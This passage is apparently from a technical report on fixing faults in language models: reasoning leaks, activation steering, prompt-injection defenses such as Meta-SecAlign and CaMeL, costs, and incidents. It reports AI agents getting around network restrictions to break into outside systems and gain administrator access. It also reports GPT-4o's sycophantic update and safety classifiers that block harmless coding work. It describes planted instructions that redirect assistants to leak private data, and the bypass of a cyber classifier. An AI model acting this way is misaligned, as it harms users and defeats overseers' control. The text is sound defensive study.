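A different problem arises when outsiders can read the reasoning, as they can with many open models. Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained the forbidden material, whatever the final answer was. If each token has at least a chance p of revealing something harmful, the chance that L tokens reveal it is at least

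1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, that is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000 tokens. In the experiments, one distilled DeepSeek model's score for resisting injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% by this measure, and its score for keeping secrets fell by about 60 points.

The harm from unwanted text in a model's visible reasoning depends on the attack. A secret that appears there has leaked, even if the final answer omits it, but an injected instruction that the model mentions and does not follow has usually done no harm, because the attacker wanted to change the final output.

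Hiding the reasoning is only a partial fix, because some models call tools while they reason. Wu and colleagues simulated this without real tools and found that a Phi-4 reasoning model avoided unsafe calls in every case with 100 tokens of reasoning, but in only about 87% of cases with 8,000. They call the evidence preliminary. A model with 100 tokens has little room to call anything, so its perfect score is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public contest, attackers extracted it from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in under 8,000 attempts.

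### Steering the model's activations

Steering intervenes more directly. Researchers find a direction v in the model's activations that goes with some behavior, then add a multiple of it while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at one layer, and α sets the strength and whether to encourage or suppress the behavior.

Steering can come close to training on a narrow problem. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with a bias toward accepting arguments that have believable conclusions but bad logic. On a measure of accuracy that penalizes this bias, Qwen2.5 7B scored 95.0 in English with steering, 98.6 with supervised fine-tuning, and 81.7 with step-by-step prompting. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 98.3, 98.8 and 69.9. But increasing the strength of the steering vector, which makes the model disregard an argument's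 content, sharply reduced performance on factual questions.

*When Personalization Misleads* applies steering to a user's history. Its method, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS), tries to remove the influence of the history only when it distorts a fact. FPPS works in three steps:

1. The developers find the layer where adding the history most changes the probability of the correct answer.
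2. At that layer, a probe estimates the probability q that the history is interfering with a fact.
3. The software adjusts the activations according to q.

The researchers tried three kinds of adjustment. The hard version acts when q passes a threshold. It subtracts the whole shift that the history caused, which returns the activation to its value without the history. The soft version adds

k (q − 0.5) s

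where s points from typical activations on personal questions to typical activations on factual ones, and k sets the strength. It pushes toward facts when q is above one half and toward the user's history when q is below. The mixed version uses the soft rule below the threshold and the hard rule above it.

The test, PFQABench, has 500 questions that need the user's history and 500 factual ones that don't. Half of each set is held out for evaluation. Each cell in the table gives the percentage correct on personal questions, then on factual ones, when the software adds relevant old chats to the prompt.

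| Model | No steering | Soft | Hard | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 35.6 / 8.8 | 36.0 / 31.2 | 25.6 / 80.8 | 34.8 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.6 / 40.4 | 35.2 / 43.6 | 31.6 / 80.8 | 33.6 / 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38.8 / 30.0 | 37.6 / 32.8 | 34.0 / 80.8 | 36.0 / 80.0 |

The mixed version recovered nearly all the factual accuracy with little loss on personal questions. But most of the gain came from removing the history's influence. Soft steering raised factual accuracy by less than 6 points in 11 of 12 settings (three models, each with four ways of supplying the history). The researchers didn't test a wrapper that recognizes factual questions and withholds the history from them, but it might do about as well, and it would also work on models whose activations the operator can't access.

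The starting scores probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers picked factual questions that resembled each user's past chats but could not be answered from them. They then instructed the model to answer "based on the relevant chat history". Removing that instruction alone might have fixed some of the errors.

Factual questions may also have been too easy to recognize. The personal questions came from one existing dataset and the factual ones from two others, and the probe trained on examples of both, so it could have learned to tell the datasets apart by their style. In ordinary use, one message can need both facts and the user's history. The attached garage matters to the answer about the generator, for example, and removing all personal influence would lose that detail along with the wish for brevity.

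The same paper reports that small models playing students learned less from personalized teachers. Their accuracy was 10.5% lower than with ordinary teachers, and FPPS recovered 7.0% on average. But the ordinary teachers were prompted to give detailed, step-by-step explanations and the personalized ones to give concise answers, so the brevity rather than the personalization may have lowered the students' accuracy.

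### Steering during training and during use

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors for steering character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated process takes a plain-language description of a trait and collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

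A developer can subtract the vector while the model is in use, to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced. Another option, called preventative steering, is to add the vector during fine-tuning. The vector makes the model more sycophantic while it learns, so training data that reward sycophancy shift the weights less in that direction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which tests the method as a baseline, adds the vector at every token throughout fine-tuning and removes it before deployment, so the finished model runs with no extra step.

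Preventative steering therefore aids training rather than replacing it. It is meant to stop fine-tuning from introducing a new fault, while consistency training teaches a model to resist a misleading prompt.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compares the two ways of steering with the vector against plain fine-tuning on three models, for hallucination and sycophancy. With both kinds of steering, general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, and text coherence stayed essentially unchanged.

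Preventative steering against hallucination did change refusals, lowering the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test by 39 to 85 points, far more than it reduced hallucination itself. Steering against sycophancy caused small shifts whose direction depended on the model and the benchmark. A large drop in harmful answers is welcome, but the developers weren't steering for it, and HarmBench doesn't measure whether the models also refused more harmless requests.

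### Side effects that general benchmarks miss

Steering during use can also weaken safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that steering made models easier to jailbreak, even though their general knowledge scores usually moved by less than 5%. However, the MMLU scores of two of the six models moved by as much as 8.5 and 12.3 points.

Some side effects of steering appear only under certain conditions. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tests steering that makes models rely more on documents in the prompt. The steering worked when the documents were relevant, and in most cases it barely changed scores on general benchmarks. When the document was misleading, accuracy fell significantly with every steering method, because the models relied more on that document too.

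*CounterSteer* (2026) uses steering to resist prompt injection, altering activations only on text that a tool has returned. With ordinary prompts, gpt-oss-20b's MMLU score stayed at 81.4%. When the MMLU questions arrived as tool output, steering lowered the score from 81.0% to 70.2%, and the model's score for following precise instructions fell by 15.2 points. Arithmetic was unaffected. Exam questions rarely arrive this way in practice, but assistants often have to reason about a page they have just fetched.

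One way to limit such side effects is to steer only when the activations look abnormal. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters it can play. Its method, activation capping, measures how far the current activation lies along that direction and raises the value to a set minimum if it is lower. Otherwise it changes nothing.

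Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared selective with uniform steering on Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect the user's questions. The aim was to make the model disobey its system prompt, the opposite of Mu and colleagues' aim.

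Let ρ be the activation's position along the honesty direction v, now scaled to length 1, and m the boundary between honest and dishonest responses. The gentlest of their methods leaves a token alone if ρ is at or above m, and otherwise applies

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

With α = 1, this reflects the activation across the boundary to the honest side. Activations just short of the boundary therefore move little, and strongly dishonest ones move far.

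On Llama, uniform and selective steering both raised honesty to between 62 and 77 on a 100-point scale, with similar coherence in single answers. But uniform steering did the most damage to general ability, and it made the model repeat itself much more in multi-turn conversations. A developer who tested only single answers would have missed the repetition.

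## Which layer stops instructions hidden in web pages and emails?

An assistant that works with email or the web has to read text by strangers without obeying it. Suppose a user writes, "Send Tuesday's meeting notes to Priya." The assistant opens the notes, but someone else with access to the file has added a line telling AI assistants to send the notes to a different address.

This is hard to prevent because the model receives the request and the notes as one stream of tokens. Databases once had a similar weakness, since text typed into a web form could become part of a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's text separately, which language models have no reliable way to do. A blanket ban on following instructions in documents would block too much, because people want assistants to learn how a service works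 from its documentation or do what a colleague's email asks.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) tries to build the missing separation between instructions and untrusted text into the model. The software puts untrusted text into its own message type, called "input", and ensures that nothing in the text can close that message and open another. The researchers then use direct preference optimization (DPO) to teach the model what the message markers mean.

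They start from a public set of requests with accompanying data and plant an unrelated request in the data. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a dish, the data say "Omelette", and the planted text asks about the origins of yoga. If f is the model before training, each training example consists of

prompt x = request + data with the planted instruction

preferred answer y₁ = f(request + clean data)

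rejected answer y₂ = f(planted instruction)

Training makes the omelette recipe more likely relative to the answer about yoga. As in consistency training, the model supplies its own target, which is the response it would have written if nobody had tampered with the data.

An earlier method, SecAlign, always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data in its training examples. Models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in agent tasks was often the user's own request. A Llama model trained this way returned an empty message when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. Meta-SecAlign places about half of the injected instructions before the data. This change alone raised the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo, the benchmark Mu and colleagues also used, from 15.5% to 84.5%.

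The table gives percentages for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Measure | No defense | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, AgentDojo | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| Tasks completed, web navigation | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Successful attacks, text-processing tasks | 99.7 | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| Successful attacks, optimized against the model | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

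SecAlign's perfect security on AgentDojo means little, because an agent that completes only 6% of its tasks seldom does anything an attacker could exploit. Meta-SecAlign kept the model useful, losing at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight measures. Its large gain on AgentDojo is specific to this Llama model, which often failed to call a tool or repeated the same call without the extra training. Three other models, including the much newer Qwen3.6 27B, each lost one or two points.

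The source of the training answers also mattered. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on answers from GPT-5 instead of its own, it completed only 57.7% of AgentDojo tasks, and 36.2% of attacks on text-processing tasks succeeded.

When asked to rephrase commands without carrying them out, the trained model succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original, so training did not simply teach the model to skip over commands.

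The main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that an attacker who can use the model's weights to search for effective wording still succeeds almost half the time. Chen and colleagues say they have not solved prompt injection. The method also depends on the software correctly labeling text as trusted or untrusted. If the user says "do whatever Tuesday's notes ask", neither label fits the notes.

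### Training and a warning in Gemini

Google has tested training together with defenses outside the model. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini access to a simulated email account or calendar. Earlier in the conversation, the user had mentioned something private, such as a passport number. The user then asked for a summary of an email or event, which contained planted text designed to make Gemini send the private detail to the attacker. Automated attackers repeatedly revised this text against the defended model, and the researchers measured how well the best version worked in new conversations.

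One of the most effective of eight external defenses tested on Gemini 2.0 was a warning, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, it cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 100% to 10.8%. An explanation of prompt injection with examples, placed before the retrieved text, was much less effective, so the position of a warning seems to matter a good deal.

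Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked, paired with safe responses. To get these responses, the researchers ran the model with the warning on and kept the answers that ignored the attack. As with Zhao and colleagues' training on reminded answers, this moved part of a wrapper's effect into the weights. The table compares the two models without outer defenses, in percent.

| How the attacker revises the text | Email, 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 → 2.5 |
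|---|---|---|
| Searches many plain-language rewrites | 99.8 → 53.6 | 100 → 94.6 |
| One model proposes, another criticizes | 66.2 → 40.8 | 96.8 → 59.6 |
| Adds random tokens | 74.8 → 4.2 | 98.6 → 0 |

Attack success fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but the strongest attack on the calendar tool succeeded almost as often as before. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar. A test with a fixed set of old attacks would have missed this, because success on that set fell from 92% to 18%. As with filters, attackers who adapt to a defense succeed far more often than the attacks in fixed tests.

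With the warning added to Gemini 2.5, the strongest calendar attack succeeded 6.2% of the time. The two layers together therefore worked better than either one alone, though the warning evidently provided most of the protection against this attack. It is unclear how much the training added, because the 10.8% success rate with the warning alone comes from Gemini 2.0, which differs from Gemini 2.5 in many other ways.

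The warning also has a drawback that these figures don't measure. An assistant told not to reveal private information might refuse to send confidential notes to Priya, even though the user asked it to. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which makes the warning hard to use in a product.

### The same model with and without safeguards

Separating the effects of each layer requires running the same attacks on the same model with the outer safeguards on and off. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 and reported the results in the model's February 2026 system card. VentureBeat gives the figures for a test in which the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

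The model resisted about a fifth of the attacks, and the safeguards stopped roughly a quarter of the rest. The percentages match 11 successful attacks in 14 scenarios without the safeguards and 8 with them. If the test was that small, the safeguards made a difference in only three scenarios, and the estimate of their effect is very rough.

The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. Yet in some cases the attacks still hadn't succeeded after 200 attempts, which means the model's resistance varied greatly between scenarios. It also varied with the setting. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

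Newer models resist these attacks better. According to The Decoder, no attack on Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These results are strong, but we can't tell from a single figure for each model how much of the improvement came from training and how much from the software around it. Zero successes in 129 trials is also compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, which matters when an attacker can send thousands of emails.

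### Keeping the notes away from the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from the assumption that planted text will sometimes fool a model, and limits what can happen next. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it divides the work between two models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program. The request to send the notes to Priya would go through these steps:

1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: find Tuesday's notes, look up Priya's address, send the notes there.
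2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the notes without showing them to the planning model.
3. If a step requires understanding the notes, such as summarizing them, a "quarantined" model does it. This model has no tools, and the interpreter stores its answer as a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each action, a rule looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the action.

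The planted line never reaches a model that can act on it. Priya receives the notes, with the odd line still in them.

Now suppose the user writes, "Send the notes to whoever chaired the meeting." The address has to come from the notes, so the quarantined model reads them, and the planted line may trick it into returning the attacker's address. The plan is still the right one, but it now contains a wrong value. The labels are there for this case. For a recipient r and a message b, the operator could set the rule

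allow send(r, b) only if sources(r) ⊆ {user, address book} and r ∈ readers(b)

The attacker's address came from the notes, so the interpreter blocks the message. It would also block the message to the real chair, whose address came from the same notes. The operator could loosen the rule or require the user to confirm the address.

CaMeL therefore guarantees that text in a document cannot add steps to the plan, and that a value cannot enter an action if the rules forbid it. Both guarantees depend on the interpreter working correctly and on the rules being right. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a rule can be wrong. CaMeL's rule for payments requires the recipient to come from the user. It would block "pay the bill from this email", because the payee's details are in the email. But the rule restricts only who receives the money, so if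 the user asks to repay Joe for a bouquet and the assistant looks up the price online, a planted instruction could inflate the amount. CaMeL also doesn't check whether content is true. If planted text leads the quarantined model to write a false summary, the interpreter will send that summary to Priya.

How many more tasks an agent fails when its plan is fixed in advance depends on the kind of work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while performing tasks about as well as an undefended agent. But Xiang and colleagues note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or permissions mid-task, so the benchmark could hardly show a large drop in performance. Such changes are common in ordinary work. If a plan calls for last week's sales figures from a service that has since moved to a new address,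 an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed request. An agent that debugs software can't know which files it will need until it has read the error messages.

Plans could include branches for such cases, but nobody can anticipate every error, and an attacker who controls the data may be able to choose the branch. Labels are also a problem, because when a model combines text from several sources, the software has to assume that every source influenced the output. A summary of ten files therefore carries the labels of all ten, and after enough steps almost everything carries every label.

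### A test of both kinds of defense

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, compares model training to rules outside the model. Its agents work at a command line on tasks such as fixing bugs or setting up software, and may run any shell command. The attacker's instructions are in the files and program output that the agents read. Without defenses, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across 19 models.

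The researchers built two system-level controls. One uses a fixed policy that depends only on the user's request, an idea borrowed from CaMeL. The other follows Progent, a system that permits only the actions a task needs. Both check each command and replace forbidden ones with a harmless placeholder. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of tasks completed, based on 200 combinations of attack and task for each model and condition.

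| Model | Attacks: no control | CaMeL-style | Progent-style | Tasks: no control | CaMeL-style | Progent-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 48.5 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 23.6 | 25.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5 | 55.2 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 27.1 | – | – | – |

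Neither control reduced attacks by an amount distinguishable from chance. The only clear change was an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Progent-style control. Both controls made most models complete fewer tasks, and three of them lost most of their usefulness under the Progent-style one.

In a paired test on 400 combinations, Meta-SecAlign reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 29.6% to 7.8% on Llama 3.3 70B. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

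With 200 combinations, each rate is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. It does rule out anything like the near-immunity that CaMeL showed on AgentDojo. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their conclusion covers only their own adaptations. That limit matters a great deal because their CaMeL-style control has no quarantined model. The same model reads the hostile text and chooses the next command, which CaMeL was designed to avoid. A shell command also gives a rule less information to check than a request to an email tool with a labeled recipient. Some of the attacks require only a small change to a project file, which takes the same commands as legitimate work.

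The scoring also favors training over boundary controls, because training can change what a model tries to do and boundary controls only affect what happens afterward. A judge model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and counts an attack as successful if the agent adopts the attacker's goal. The instructions to human annotators, which mirror the judge's, count even unsuccessful attempts. An agent that tries to obey the attacker but is blocked can therefore still count as compromised. By contrast, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* doesn't count a forbidden action as a violation if the software blocks it in time. INFUSE also has a score based on traces left in the system, such as altered files, which would measure boundary controls more fairly, but the comparison above doesn't use it.

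A wrapper can also act on what the model reads, and in INFUSE that worked better. In a set of cases chosen because attacks often succeed there, 58.2% of attacks succeeded on average across five models. Putting the user's task in brackets, telling the model to follow nothing else, and repeating this after every command reduced the rate to 14.3%. Markers around untrusted text, with a short reminder, lowered the original rate by 32.5 points. Two general-purpose safety classifiers left it near 44%, perhaps because they were built for chat. Bracketing lowered Gemma 3 12B's task completion rate by 16.9 points, although two other models completed more tasks. The attackers didn't adapt to the defense, so the figures may overstate how well it works.

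The choice of agent software also affects whether attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, and only 102 of 456 succeeded again. Some would have failed on a second try even in the original software, because the researchers had selected attacks that worked once.

### The case for enforcing rules outside the model

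Like *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Xiang and colleagues want software outside the model to make the final decision on risky actions. One objection is that models are becoming robust enough to make this unnecessary, and that outer controls are expensive and get in the way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that training prevents many attacks, but argues that a model has to infer from ambiguous language what the user has authorized, and that a small change in the input can alter its decision. People can read a rule, check it against a specification and tighten it without reopening gaps they have already closed, but retraining a model offers no such assurance.

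The attack on Meta-SecAlign that still succeeded 47.1% of the time supports this view. The paper goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses that rely on the model. Opus 5's results show that training, perhaps with help from safeguards, can at least make ordinary attacks rare.

Critics also object that a capable enough model will break out of any containment. The paper discusses a case from OpenAI's internal tests, in which agents used a shared service for downloading software to get around network restrictions. They broke into systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker directing them. The paper responds that the containment was incomplete because the shared service could make unchecked outside requests. That diagnosis is fair here, but it is weaker as a general defense because one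 can say after any breach that the boundary had a gap. Ordinary products have such gaps too. Claude Code once required approval for most commands that could send data to unknown sites, but one was overlooked, and a researcher showed that an attacker could plant text that made Claude Code use it to leak passwords and keys.

The two papers disagree about how to decide cases that fixed rules can't settle, such as whether the chair's address in the notes is genuine. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against relying on a second model, because attackers can manipulate it too and nobody can prove what it will decide. It favors translating the user's wishes into formal rules and verifying them, which it acknowledges is an unsolved problem. Xiang and colleagues think some decisions need a model's grasp of context. They would show the judging model only a structured summary, such as "new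 recipient, taken from the notes", and never the notes. They accept that this gives up any complete guarantee, and aim to make successful attacks harder.

With training alone, a model that recognizes and ignores the planted line will still send Priya the rest of the notes, even though someone has evidently tampered with the file. An outer layer that recorded the attempt could pause and ask the user whether to continue. But people often approve such requests without understanding them, which is why *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the user among the weak points that a design has to allow for.

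## How quickly, at what cost and by whom can each fix be applied?

The organization that discovers a fault may not be able to apply the best fix for it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, distinguishes model developers from "inference providers", which host and run models, and "deployers", which serve models or applications to end users. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT, while a shop that builds a customer-service assistant on a hosted model is only a deployer.

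### Who can change what

The table shows the changes that each party can usually make.

| Fix | Business using a hosted model | Developer that hosts its own model | Anyone running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, memory, second pass, tool limits | Yes, in its own product | Yes | Yes |
| Filters | Can add its own, can't remove the developer's | Yes | Can add or remove any |
| Temperature and reasoning length | Only the settings on offer | Yes | Yes |
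| Probes and steering | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Sometimes, through the provider | Yes | Yes |
| Pretraining | No | Yes | Can only train the released weights further |
| Return to an earlier version | While the provider still offers it | Yes, for all users at once | On its own copies only |

Businesses that build on another firm's model can run their own filters, though they sometimes leave this to the model's developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that classifiers and user monitoring may also be relevant to these businesses. Because a business can't see a hosted model's activations, its filter has to work from text alone.

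An open-weight model gives whoever runs it nearly all of the developer's options. A hospital could add probes and train the model on its own cases. Because the filter is a separate program, someone who wants no safeguards can leave it out. If the developer later finds a fault in the weights, it can publish a better version but can't recall the copies people already have.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

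OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

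Restoring the old weights was a model-level fix, but it was fast because it required no training. It also discarded any improvements in the update, which was meant to make better use of memory and bring in fresher data.

OpenAI traces the fault mainly to training. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

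The original system prompt may have contributed. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin as saying the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". That message included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference. OpenAI gives no figures for the new prompt's effect, so we can't tell how much the old one contributed. OpenAI also restored the old model, which suggests it didn't think changing the prompt was enough.

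Several checks before the launch failed to stop the update:

- Tests on fixed sets of prompts looked good, but none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it shared a weakness with the training signal.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the numbers were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

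OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). A paired test, which asks the same question on behalf of users with opposite opinions, could have shown whether the model was breaking that rule. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block launches over behavior problems, even when user trials looked good.

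### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the classifiers and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of this, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

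Anthropic changed the filter. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a newly trained safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and mentions no change to the weights of Fable 5. When the classifier blocks a request, the software tells the user and passes the request to a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier was ready within 18 days of the order, and in that time Anthropic also reviewed Amazon's report with the government.

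The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. In a later post, Anthropic lists debugging among the uses that its classifiers aren't intended to block.

By Anthropic's own account, the gain in security was small. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code. Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", and it says the technique got only requests of this kind past them. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but if it is right, the new classifier did more to satisfy the government than to stop attackers, and it inconvenienced programmers.

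Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 and went to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 has "fewer safeguards", but the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* calls it the version without safeguards. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists safety classifiers as a feature of Fable 5 only.

An advantage of filters is that a developer can switch them off for one customer and leave them on for another. If Anthropic had removed the hacking skills through training instead of using a filter, the defenders would have lost them too, unless the company kept two sets of weights.

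### A cost comparison

Suppose a business finds that its assistant leaves safety warnings out of short answers. It considers three fixes: an editor that revises every answer, which takes an extra call (as in Pref-Aligner); a cheap filter that sends the most suspicious 5% of answers to that editor; and fine-tuning the assistant. The prices below are invented.

- The editor costs $0.004 per answer.
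- The filter costs $0.0002 per answer.
- The fine-tune costs $40,000 once, made up of $15,000 for data and training and $25,000 for retesting.

With the filter, the average cost per answer is

0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.004 = $0.0004

| Invented example: total cost after | 1 million answers | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor on every answer | $4,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Filter, then editor for 5% | $400 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
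| Fine-tune | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

If F is the one-time cost of training and c is the wrapper's running cost per answer, training becomes cheaper once the number of answers passes F/c. That threshold is 10 million answers if the wrapper is the editor and 100 million if it is the filter. A business that serves a million answers a month would reach the editor's threshold in ten months and the filter's in more than eight years.

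If the filter escalates 20% of the time instead of 5%, the cost per answer rises to $0.001 and the break-even point falls to 40 million answers. An extra line in the prompt is cheaper than any of these. At $1 per million tokens, 50 more tokens cost $0.00005 per answer, so training would break even only after 800 million answers.

These totals don't show how many answers each fix repairs. Suppose that 3% of answers lack a needed warning, that the editor repairs 60% of the faulty answers it receives, and that the filter flags half of the faulty answers. Out of 10 million answers, 300,000 are faulty. Editing everything repairs 180,000 of them for $40,000, while filtering first repairs 90,000 for $4,000. Filtering is cheaper per repair, at about 4 cents compared with 22. But the extra 90,000 repairs from editing everything cost 40 cents each, which is little if a missing warning could lead someone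 to run a generator in a garage.

Some fixes also slow replies. An editor that revises finished drafts delays every reply, or only one in 20 if the filter is used. A fine-tuned model needn't be slower than the original, though a provider might charge more to host it.

For a large developer, labor may matter more than running costs. Anthropic has cut the computing power its filters use to a small fraction of the earlier amount, but in the month before Fable 5's launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. Similarly, the training run for a fine-tune can take far less time than checking that nothing else has changed.

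### Keeping a fix working

All of these fixes need upkeep because the underlying model keeps changing. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, each with new post-training, in the year before its account of the rollback.

A prompt that works on one version of a model may do nothing on the next. In PrefEval, a reminder that greatly improved one model's performance in long conversations did nothing for another. A text filter will still run after an update, but the new model may phrase harmful answers differently or respond to different attacks, so the filter's developers have to measure its misses and false alarms again. Probes are more fragile because they depend on one model's activations, which even a modest fine-tune can shift.

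A business that switches to a new model has to repeat its fine-tuning, because it can't copy the changed weights across. The old training data may no longer be suitable, since Irpan and colleagues found that answers from an older model can make a newer one worse. The fault may also be gone in the new model, so it makes sense to run the paired test again before paying for any repair.

The cost comparison changes once it includes upkeep. Suppose the provider replaces the model every six months. The fine-tune then costs $40,000 per version, and retesting either wrapper costs, say, $10,000. Training becomes cheaper than the editor at

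(40,000 − 10,000) / 0.004 = 7.5 million answers per version

and cheaper than the filter at 75 million. These come to 1.25 million and 12.5 million answers a month. A business with less traffic than that will never recover the cost of training, because each new version starts the count again.

A fine-tune needs more retesting than a new prompt or a filter because a change to the weights can affect any answer. The GPT-4o update and the weaker instruction-following in Chen and colleagues' study are both examples. A new prompt can also have side effects, as McLaughlin's remark shows, but an operator can undo it in minutes. A filter's side effects are easier to find because most are mistaken blocks or delays.

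A business may also have to retest when it has changed nothing. A company with a coding tool built on Fable 5 would have seen more blocked requests after July 1, whatever it did to its own prompts. Anthropic says it may change its classifiers again in response to feedback and can adjust the size of the safety margin. A business that ran a small set of test questions every week would notice such changes sooner than if it waited for customers to complain.

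### How developers combine the layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out four layers: model alignment, sandboxing (limits on the files, tools and networks the model can reach), safeguards that block requests or actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, another is meant to prevent the harm, reduce it or at least raise an alarm.

The mix of system-level and model-level fixes changes as a model moves toward release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, lists the main layers of safeguards at each stage.

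| Stage | Where the model runs | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Use by employees | Real work, with access to the internet and company systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Products for people and organizations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

During training, OpenAI depends on containment to prevent harm because it doesn't yet rely on alignment. Containment can do less after release, when the model has to be useful in settings that OpenAI doesn't control.

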